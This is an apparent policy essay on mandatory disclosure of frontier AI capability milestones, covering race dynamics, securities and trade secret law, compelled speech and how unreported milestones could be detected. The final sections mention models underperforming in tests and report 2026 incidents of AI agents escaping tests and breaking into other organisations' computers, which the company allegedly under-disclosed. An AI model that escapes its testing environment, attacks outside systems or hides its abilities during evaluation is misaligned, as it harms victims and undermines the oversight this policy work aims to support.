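A disclosure law could produce better evidence by requiring the regulator to log every warning it receives and how it responded. An inspector general could read the log immediately, and the public could read a redacted version a year later. If the log showed that officials had repeatedly ignored serious warnings, Congress would have a much stronger reason to make the reports public. De Mooy similarly suggests that the law could require the agency to notify an inspector general or Congress of failures to report, and could let the programme expire if the failures continued.

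The candour argument depends on how much more companies would tell officials than they would tell the public. The four developers that cooperated with METR knew they could remove material before publication, which suggests that confidentiality helps when participation is voluntary. It should matter less under a mandate, since developers would have to answer specific questions regardless of who would read the answers. Confidentiality would still help with things a statute can't easily specify, such as an employee's doubts about a test or early signs that a model is behaving strangely.

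A rule could require a short public notice when a model reaches a milestone and a longer confidential report to the regulator with the evidence. The regulator could then see what each company had left out of the public notice and object if the omission changed the meaning.

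## Would an announcement help rivals catch up?

Rivals would read a public notice as closely as anyone. It could affect them in three ways:

- They get proof of possibility, meaning they learn that someone has achieved a result and can stop wondering whether it can be done.
- They learn roughly how the developer did it.
- They, their investors or their governments feel behind and race harder, even if they have learned nothing useful.

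The bare notice that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed should show rivals that a capability is possible but not how to achieve it, and the method is usually much more useful. Suppose a company sees five ways to build a model that can do a researcher's work. It thinks there is an even chance that exactly one of them works and can't tell which, so each has a 10 percent chance. Learning that another company has succeeded raises each chance to 20 percent, whereas learning which way that company used raises the chance for that way to nearly 100 percent. If the company was already 95 percent sure that one of the five would work, the notice would only raise each chance from 19 percent to 20.

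### How quickly AI developers have matched each other

| Earlier result | What rivals could see | Matching result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | A product and an outline of the training method | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | About four months |
| OpenAI's o3, announced December 2024 | Test scores, then a product from April 2025 | xAI's Grok 4, July 2025, if not an earlier model | At most seven months from the announcement and three from the release |
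| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | Test results, while only chosen partners could use the model | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026, which matched an early version | 16 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A product | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026, on short hacking tasks | Four months |

OpenAI's o1 works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI hid most of those steps from users but said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way. DeepSeek had an outline of OpenAI's method and a product to study, which is much more than a capability notice would provide. It had also used reinforcement learning on a mathematics model by February 2024, seven months before o1. The case shows that a capable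 rival can close such a gap in about four months, but not whether o1 sped DeepSeek up or what DeepSeek would have done with only a one-line notice.

The o3 announcement is closer to a bare notice, because OpenAI published scores four months before customers could use the model. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was within a point of o3 in June 2025, and Grok 4 matched o3 in July. But rivals had been building reasoning models since o1, so the o3 announcement may have contributed little to their progress in 2025.

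Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence that rivals sometimes catch up without help from an announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. AISI then tested GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the hardest hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made 16 days before its release. AISI thought these abilities were a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, keeping Mythos secret would not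 have stopped OpenAI from reaching a similar level.

The match was less close than it first looked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. In later tests by AISI, a newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. Epoch estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 about three, which would put OpenAI roughly four months behind. These estimates are very uncertain, with 90 percent ranges of three to thirteen months for Mythos and one to five for GPT-5.5.

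### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models matter most for dangerous abilities, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the figure for long attacks as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

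Estimates for general ability are similar. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and its earlier estimate was three months. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private tests and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. The post also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

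None of these averages predicts how quickly open models will match an unusually large jump. AISI said its figure does not show whether open models will repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the strongest open model in a later British and American test was still well behind at exploiting software flaws. It suggested distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, as a possible explanation. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a notice about an unreleased model would give rivals nothing to distil. Nearly all the lags above are measured from a release, so rivals would probably take longer than that to catch up after a bare notice.

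A notice can cost a developer only as much lead as the time between the notice and the day its rivals would have found out anyway. Suppose a rival needs four months to match a result once it knows the result is possible, and a developer reaches a milestone on January 1 and reports it on January 8:

- If the developer releases the model on February 15, the rival catches up on May 8 instead of June 15, about five weeks sooner.
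- If the developer releases it on July 1, the rival catches up nearly six months sooner.
- If the developer never releases it, the lost lead has no clear limit.

These are worst cases, because they assume that the rival was doing nothing beforehand. But the objection is strongest for models that companies keep for their own research, which are the ones supporters of disclosure most want to hear about. Disclosing hacking ability would also have a benefit, because network defenders would get the same extra weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that defenders' head start after the Mythos announcement was already disappearing faster than expected.

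### The atomic bomb

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and, within days, published the Smyth Report, an official account of the science and industrial processes behind them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, on August 29, 1949. That gap doesn't show how much the disclosure helped, because Stalin had authorised a bomb project during the war and spies had passed its scientists secret information about the American one. The first Soviet bomb roughly copied the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

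Before Hiroshima, Soviet leaders already knew that a bomb was probably possible, and Soviet scientists knew a good deal about how to make one. The bombing mainly made the Soviet project more urgent, and Stalin quickly gave it far more resources. This is better evidence that an announcement can push rivals to race than that it helps them by proving something is possible. It's also a poor comparison for a notice, because a country that sees a rival destroy two cities has much more reason to hurry than a company reading that a model passed a test. Nobody knows when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if the Americans had kept theirs secret. The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by physicists working on the American project, argued that the United States could not keep its atomic discoveries secret indefinitely anyway.

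Secrecy can also reveal that a project exists. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American physics journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded, without any leaked information, that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. Flyorov's influence is hard to measure, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there.

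Outsiders can also infer what AI companies are doing from indirect evidence. Willison used a chart of OpenAI's spending on AI to guess when its staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic or OpenAI suddenly stopped publishing figures on automated research, rivals would draw conclusions from that. Reporting rules would also make silence more informative, because rivals could infer from the lack of a notice that nobody covered by the rule had reached the milestone.

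### How much would leak if companies published their methods?

The AI Futures Project has roughly estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under the three options in its AI 2040 plan that allow new models. It guesses about 67 percent under total research transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency, and 14 percent under algorithmic security, where researchers may not leave the site.

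The estimates depend on how much progress comes from ideas that people can see and copy, such as a new model architecture, and how much comes from improving large datasets, some of which would stay hidden even under total transparency. The group called the figures very rough best guesses and said its members were not security experts. It wanted experts to make their own forecasts, including how long each leak would take.

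The figure for filtered transparency is high mainly because researchers can memorise many algorithms. Companies today let staff go home and change employers, so some of their methods probably already reach rivals this way, even without a disclosure rule.

Even a large leak of algorithms would give a secret project only part of what it needs, because the project would still have to get chips. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, a 67 percent leak of algorithms would pass on about a third of total progress. A 47 percent leak would pass on just under a quarter, and a 14 percent leak would pass on 7 percent.

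These percentages aren't evidence against a rule that requires only a notice, because they describe code, experiments and model designs, none of which a notice would contain. AI 2040's argument that openness would calm the race doesn't apply either, because it depends on rivals being able to copy each new algorithm immediately. After a bare notice, the developer would still have its advantage, so rivals would still have a reason to race.

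### Companies already advertise milestones

Supporters can reply that AI companies already tell rivals more than a notice would. OpenAI's figures linked perplexity levels to new abilities, and competitors could use them to guess what their own next models might do. Anthropic has published the share of its research that Claude leads. After September 2026, serious rivals did not need a government notice to learn that AI could do a substantial part of AI research.

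This reply is good for abilities that companies have already announced, but voluntary announcements are a biased sample. A mandate would also reveal milestones that companies preferred to keep quiet, possibly including full automation of research, and those disclosures would probably help rivals more than past announcements have.

### Exaggerated announcements

Announcements can also make rivals race towards a capability that a company has exaggerated. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read model releases sceptically, mainly as advertising to customers and investors, though they may contain true claims. It criticises Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, for repeating Anthropic's claims about Mythos with little analysis. Wiblin replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether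 people had overstated the model's abilities.

The evidence on how much Mythos improved on earlier models is mixed. Epoch AI concluded that it was clearly much better at exploiting software flaws, but was less sure that it was much better at finding them. At 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so companies were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted an unnamed person who thought the practical change was that the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones. Rivals who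 read the announcement in April could not have told which of these claims were right.

A developer might also exaggerate its capabilities to convince rivals, or their investors, that they can't catch up. There is little public evidence that an AI company has tried this, and it would be hard to prove. Exaggerating could easily backfire. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and the United States expanded its own arsenal. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

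A disclosure rule would reduce this danger if it defined the milestone and someone checked the evidence, as was done with the satellites. A knowingly false report could also expose a company to legal action for misleading investors. But a regulator that published companies' claims without checking them would give exaggerated claims more authority than a press release would. A company that feared encouraging its rivals might instead understate what its model can do.

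### Could reporting calm a race?

Race pressure depends on what people believe about their rivals, and those beliefs may have little to do with how useful the technology is. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike the open models of mid-2026. Even a carefully worded announcement might get a similar reaction if it appeared to show one country pulling ahead.

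Kokotajlo argues that AI companies are already racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement can't make them go much faster. That may have been nearly true when he wrote it in April 2025, but it was less clearly true after August 2026, when OpenAI restricted its work on Astra for safety reasons. If a company is able to slow down, a rival's announcement could frighten it out of doing so.

Supporters can also argue that a race is worse when nobody knows who is winning. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of a German bomb became a main reason for the American project, though Germany never came close to building one. If every developer reported at the same time, a company would not have to guess how capable its rivals' models were.

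Reports could make developers more or less willing to slow down, depending on what they contain. Imagine a developer that has just reached a milestone and could spend an extra month testing the model before using it for research. If no rival has reported the milestone, the developer can take the month with less fear of losing its lead. If two rivals reported it last week, the developer may skip the tests. GPT-5.5 came 16 days after the Mythos announcement, which suggests that rivals may often be close. In that case, reports would give developers little reason to slow down.

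Learning that a rival is behind may not calm a race either. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the Manhattan Project continued. Reports would probably do more to calm a race if developers had also agreed on limits, such as the shared limits Pachocki proposed, because each company could then see whether the others were keeping to them. On their own, the reports would only give companies the information they need to decide whether slowing down is safe.

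American law could require simultaneous reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but probably not from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, the Chinese developers of several leading open models. Anyone can test those models, but only after the companies publish them. Chinese developers could therefore read American notices without filing any, while American companies would still have to guess what their Chinese rivals had not yet released.

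## What do securities, trade secret and free speech law allow?

Congress could require every frontier developer listed on a US stock exchange to announce publicly, within four business days, that one of its internal models can automate its research. Securities law doesn't already impose that duty. A developer that didn't want to help its rivals could ask a court to strike down the rule. Trade secret law would give it a weak claim over the fact that the model has this ability, and a much stronger one over how it built the model. The outcome of a free speech challenge is harder to predict, because courts disagree about how freely the government can make a company describe its own technology.

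### Which developers are listed

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on November 18, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was still private on December 1, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that it had pushed its own offering to the first half of 2027. OpenAI cited growing doubt about the safety of AI models as one reason for the delay, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026).

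The rule in the example would therefore apply to Anthropic, Google and Meta but not OpenAI. Congress could avoid this by covering frontier developers whether or not they are listed, as ARI's blueprint does.

### When an unreleased model is material

Most disclosure duties in securities law, like the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, apply only to material information. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter. If a new ability had a 5 percent chance of raising the value of a $1.5 trillion company by half, the expected gain would be $37.5 billion. Courts don't apply this as a formula, but it shows how an uncertain result can still be material.

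A model that could automate research would almost certainly be material to Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if this plan failed. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, which investors would expect better models to help pay for.

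Smaller advances are harder to judge. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, that it was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so a reasonable investor might not have cared much about it.

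Even a large advance may have an unclear effect on a company's share price. After Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the company probably lacked the chips to serve it at scale. An ability a company can't sell might still help it build the next model, or might only add to its costs and legal risks.

### Why a company can usually stay silent

A company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The Supreme Court said so in *Basic* and again in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). The duty to disclose has to come from somewhere else, such as an SEC form or a stock offering.

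*SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 federal appeals court decision, is the closest older parallel to a secret AI breakthrough. In November 1963 a mining company drilled a remarkably rich hole in Ontario and kept the result quiet while it bought the surrounding land. Some employees bought the company's shares in the meantime. The court held that the company had a legitimate business reason for its silence, but that employees who knew about the discovery could not trade on it. The company faced legal trouble over a press release the following April that played down rumours of a major find, four days before it announced the discovery.

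An AI developer that found an extraordinary ability in an internal model could similarly keep quiet about it while using the model, provided it stopped insiders from trading and said nothing misleading. The subject would eventually come up in its regular reports, which under the SEC's Regulation S-K cover material risks, known trends that are reasonably likely to affect results, and the status of new products. But a newly listed company's first report may not be due for months. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic marked itself as a non-accelerated filer, a status that gives it 90 days after the end of the year to file its annual report. If it made such a discovery in early December, its first annual report would be due almost four months later.

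Nasdaq comes closer to imposing a general duty. Its Rule 5250(b)(1) tells listed companies to promptly disclose any material information likely to affect the value of their shares, and its guidance lists new products and discoveries among the examples. The guidance lets a company wait if it can keep the information confidential and immediate disclosure would harm its plans. Most developers could probably claim this exception for an internal model. Nasdaq can halt trading or delist a company for breaking the rule, but it is unlikely to delist a trillion-dollar company over the timing of one announcement.

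### Half-truths

A company has less freedom to stay silent once it has started talking. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, to sue over a pure omission. They can sue over an omission that makes the company's statements misleading.

A company's risk warnings can mislead investors if the risk has already occurred. In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. It kept this quiet, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed a lawsuit by investors over these statements to proceed.

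In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that models could copy flaws into their successors in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reported a further warning, that near-future models could substantially automate AI development. The warnings include no test results or dates for any unreleased model.

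Describing automated AI research as only a possible danger would be a legal problem for Anthropic if it already had a model that could do it. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over a registration statement that was misleading when it took effect, even if the company didn't mean to mislead them. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had automated its research by November 18, but the rule gives any developer going public a strong reason to check whether a danger it describes as possible has already happened.

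SEC staff also read a draft prospectus before investors do, and they can ask the company to support its claims or say more about its risks. Anthropic made five confidential amendments before it filed publicly, according to the National Law Review. The staff's job is to protect investors, though, and they don't test models.

### Private companies

The anti-fraud rules cover sales of shares in private companies too. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about what its technology could do. OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from investors in December 2026. The same rules would apply if it exaggerated an internal model's abilities to those investors.

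But private fundraising doesn't lead to public disclosure. OpenAI could show investors its best unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement and tell nobody else, so some fund managers might know more about frontier AI than most members of Congress.

### Selective disclosure by listed companies

Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, restricts this kind of private briefing by listed companies. If Anthropic's chief executive deliberately told a fund manager about a material new ability, the company would have to tell the public at the same time. If a senior official disclosed it by accident, the company would have to announce it within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever came later.

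Regulation FD mainly covers conversations with investment professionals, and with shareholders who are likely to trade on what they hear. Officials who receive a developer's report are in neither group. The regulation also exempts disclosures to an investor or evaluator who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. A listed developer could therefore send a capability report to CAISI, or let METR examine the model, without having to tell the public.

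### What a company can say during a share offering

The Securities Act also limits publicity around a share sale. Before a company publicly files its registration statement, it generally can't make offers, and the SEC may treat publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. Exceptions let the company approach certain large investors and publish a notice with limited details. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic used the exception for notices to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, without giving the number of shares or their price. After the public filing, a company can promote the shares, but it must make written offers through a prospectus that meets the SEC's rules. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* attributed the cautious wording of Anthropic's October announcement to these limits.

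Breaking the limits can be awkward even for a large company. Shortly before Google's share offering in 2004, Playboy published an interview with the company's founders. Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

Anthropic kept publishing facts about its technology despite these limits. Days after the June notice, it reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its merged code and called for an industry-wide pause, according to Fortune (2026). It described Model 2 in August. The SEC protects the release of factual business information that a company regularly gives to people other than investors, and Anthropic had been publishing research and safety reports for years.

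No rule bans a company from reporting technical results during the quiet period after its listing, but doing so carries some legal risk. For 25 days, dealers selling the new shares must make the prospectus available to buyers, and companies avoid saying anything that might look like an addition to it. This supports thezvi's concern about Anthropic publishing perplexity figures before December 14, because the figures would have been a new kind of disclosure and investors would have compared them with OpenAI's. Congress could remove the doubt by providing that a capability notice required by law does not count as an offer.

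### Is the fact of a capability a trade secret?

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it. A training method fits this definition well, because a rival could use it for years and Anthropic or OpenAI would spend a great deal to protect it.

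The fact that a model can do research is a harder case. Keeping it secret denies rivals proof that such a model is possible, but the secrecy has value only until the company announces the ability or sells a product that shows it, or until a rival develops the same ability.

Older trade secret law would probably not have protected information about an unreleased model's capabilities. The 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, excluded information about single or short-lived events in a business, such as the planned launch date of a new product model. Most modern statutes dropped that exclusion. A developer could now argue that information kept secret for only six months still qualifies as a trade secret, but no court seems to have decided this for an AI capability.

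### When forced disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose the data and use them to assess rivals' products.

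The outcome depended on when Monsanto had handed over the data:

- Before October 22, 1972, the law did not promise confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and could not claim a taking.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law did promise to protect data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those could be a taking.
- After September 30, 1978, a revised law told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto could submit them on those terms or not sell the pesticide, so it again had no claim.

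Even where there was a taking, the remedy was compensation. The Court would not block the disclosure.

A disclosure law for AI would benefit from the third part of the ruling, because it would tell developers in advance what they had to report. But Monsanto had received permission to sell a product in return for its data, whereas a developer that uses a model only internally isn't asking the government for permission to do anything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court limited the government's power to treat ordinary commerce as a favour and demand property in return, though it distinguished raisins, the product in that case, from dangerous pesticides, whose sellers can be required to disclose hazards. Developers would argue that an internal model is like Horne's raisins, and the government would reply that a model able to automate AI research is more like a pesticide.

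Lower courts have struck down some disclosure rules that cover valuable secrets and upheld others. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists for each brand and allowed it to publish them. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report information about their prices, despite the companies' takings and free speech objections. Ingredient lists and pricing data are closer to the longer reports that ARI wants to keep confidential than to a bare statement that a company has some capability.

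### Public-records requests

If a developer reports only to the government, a journalist could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is required.

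This made it easier for companies to keep their reports secret, but under a 2016 amendment to the Act, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the Second Circuit interpreted this as harm to the submitting company's commercial or financial interests.

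Two developers could therefore file the same kind of figure and get different treatment. Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, so an agency would struggle to call that number confidential. A developer that had never published its own figure could make a much stronger case for confidentiality. The agency's promises also matter. If it told companies in advance that it would publish that they had reached a milestone but withhold the evidence, they couldn't easily claim that they had expected the milestone itself to stay secret.

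The lack of an exemption doesn't free officials to announce what they know. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't create that authority with an ordinary regulation of its own without a grant of power from Congress. CAISI would therefore face much less legal risk in publishing the notice Kokotajlo and Ball proposed if a statute directed it to.

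States have their own public-records laws. The risk summaries and incident reports that California's SB 53 requires are exempt from that state's law, so a request for them would probably fail.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak, and judges apply one of three tests.

| Test | Where courts tend to use it | What the government must show |
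|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial information about what a company sells | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech, or a demand for opinions on a disputed subject | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

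The choice of test often decides the case, because governments usually win under the test from *Zauderer*, a case about an Ohio rule on lawyers' advertising, and usually lose under strict scrutiny. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics advertise state services, including abortion, that they did not provide. The Court said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual disclosures about commercial products.

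An internal model fits awkwardly into these categories because it isn't for sale. The D.C. Circuit faced a similar problem in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. Congress had told listed companies to investigate whether minerals in their products helped pay for war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2015 the court confirmed that the government could not make them state that a product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges refused to apply *Zauderer* outside advertising and sales, and objected to making a company confess moral responsibility for the war. They left the duties to investigate and file reports in place. A rule requiring a company to state "Our model led 25 percent of research tasks" would therefore be much safer than one requiring it to state "our model threatens humanity".

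Recent technology cases draw a similar line between facts and opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Businesses had to give these assessments only to state officials, on request, but the court still thought California was forcing them to give opinions on harmful speech. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

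The most direct test so far for AI is *xAI v. Bonta*. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026, a federal district judge in California refused to block the law while the case went on. He found that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly to show what it would have to reveal, and thought that the law required facts about the data, not opinions. This was an early ruling by one judge on a law about products offered to the public, so it doesn't settle much about internal models, but it does show that a developer will need to identify the specific secrets it would have to disclose.

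State disclosure laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose or report information. The same objection would likely apply to a federal disclosure law, because the First Amendment also binds Congress.

A government can collect information from a company and publish it itself, without making the company speak to the public. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity. The Court suggested that the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file. The D.C. Circuit drew a similar distinction in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC*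 (2011), when it rejected a fund manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the SEC, partly because the information went only to the agency.

### The four-day announcement

Suppose that Anthropic decided on Monday, December 7, 2026, that an internal model could automate its research. Under the rule at the beginning of this section, it would have to announce this by Friday, December 11, and until then it would need to stop employees who knew from trading. Filing the notice on Form 8-K would satisfy Regulation FD. The deadline falls three days before the quiet period ends, so dealers might still be using a prospectus that treated automated research as a future possibility. The company would probably have to update that document as well.

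The announcement might move the share price sharply, and Anthropic might later find that its tests had been wrong. An honest mistake would not be fraud under Rule 10b-5, which requires an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. A company that announced the ability knowing its tests were weak would face a much greater risk of liability.

Anthropic could call the ability a trade secret and ask for compensation. It would first have to show that the bare fact that the ability exists is property, then explain why it expected secrecy after Congress had passed the rule. Its best argument would be that it received nothing from the government in return. Even if it won, the rule could remain in force, and a court would have to value a few months' lead over rivals that might have been about to make the same discovery.

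The speech challenge would be stronger because a court could block the announcement. Anthropic could argue that the notice wasn't commercial speech because the model wasn't for sale. It could also argue that whether a model "can automate research" is a disputed judgement. The government would answer that companies have long had to give investors facts they would rather keep quiet. The government's case would improve if the statute replaced that phrase about automating research with a number and a method for measuring it.

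Congress could also have CAISI make the announcement instead of the company. If Anthropic filed the notice with CAISI within four days and CAISI published it on the fifth, the public would see it a day later, but the First Amendment objection would be weaker. The rule also wouldn't depend on a stock exchange listing, so Congress could apply it to OpenAI.

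## How would a missing report be detected?

A regulator that receives no notice can't tell whether a developer has nothing to report or has failed to report something. A report could go missing in four ways:

- The developer sees the result and hides it.
- It never runs the test that would have produced the result.
- It gets an ambiguous result and reads it in its own favour.
- It tests honestly, but the model performs worse in the test than it would in real work.

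The evidence depends on why the report is missing. If a company hid a result, there are test logs and people who saw them. If it never ran the test, there is no result to find, so an investigator has to notice the gap or run the test. If it read an ambiguous result generously, its records may be complete and accurate, and the problem will show only when someone else judges the same data. If the model underperformed in testing, the company made an honest mistake, and its staff and records will support its account.

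The table gives a rough judgement of what each method of detection could catch if it worked as intended.

| Method | Hidden result | Test never run | Favourable reading | Model underperforms | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected whistleblowers | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Staff who know, and someone safe to tell |
| Record-keeping duties | Yes, if nobody alters the records | Yes | Yes, if raw results survive | Later, by retesting saved models | Test plans, logs and saved models |
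| Outside auditors | Often | Yes, against a list of required tests | Yes | Rarely | Documents, written answers and interviews |
| Embedded evaluators | Often | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Something close to an employee's access, for months |
| Government examination | Often | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Legal power to demand records and models, and expert staff |
| Compute accounts | A hint | A hint | No | No | Records of chips, power and cloud bills |
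| Outside signs | A hint | A hint | Rarely | Sometimes, after release | None |

### The incidents of 2026

No developer has yet had a legal duty to report a milestone, so there are no missed reports to count. The closest evidence comes from incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests or broke into other organisations' computers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar events. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of them.

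No court has tested these claims. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. Both accounts could be true, since a company can tell every victim privately and still give the public an incomplete list.

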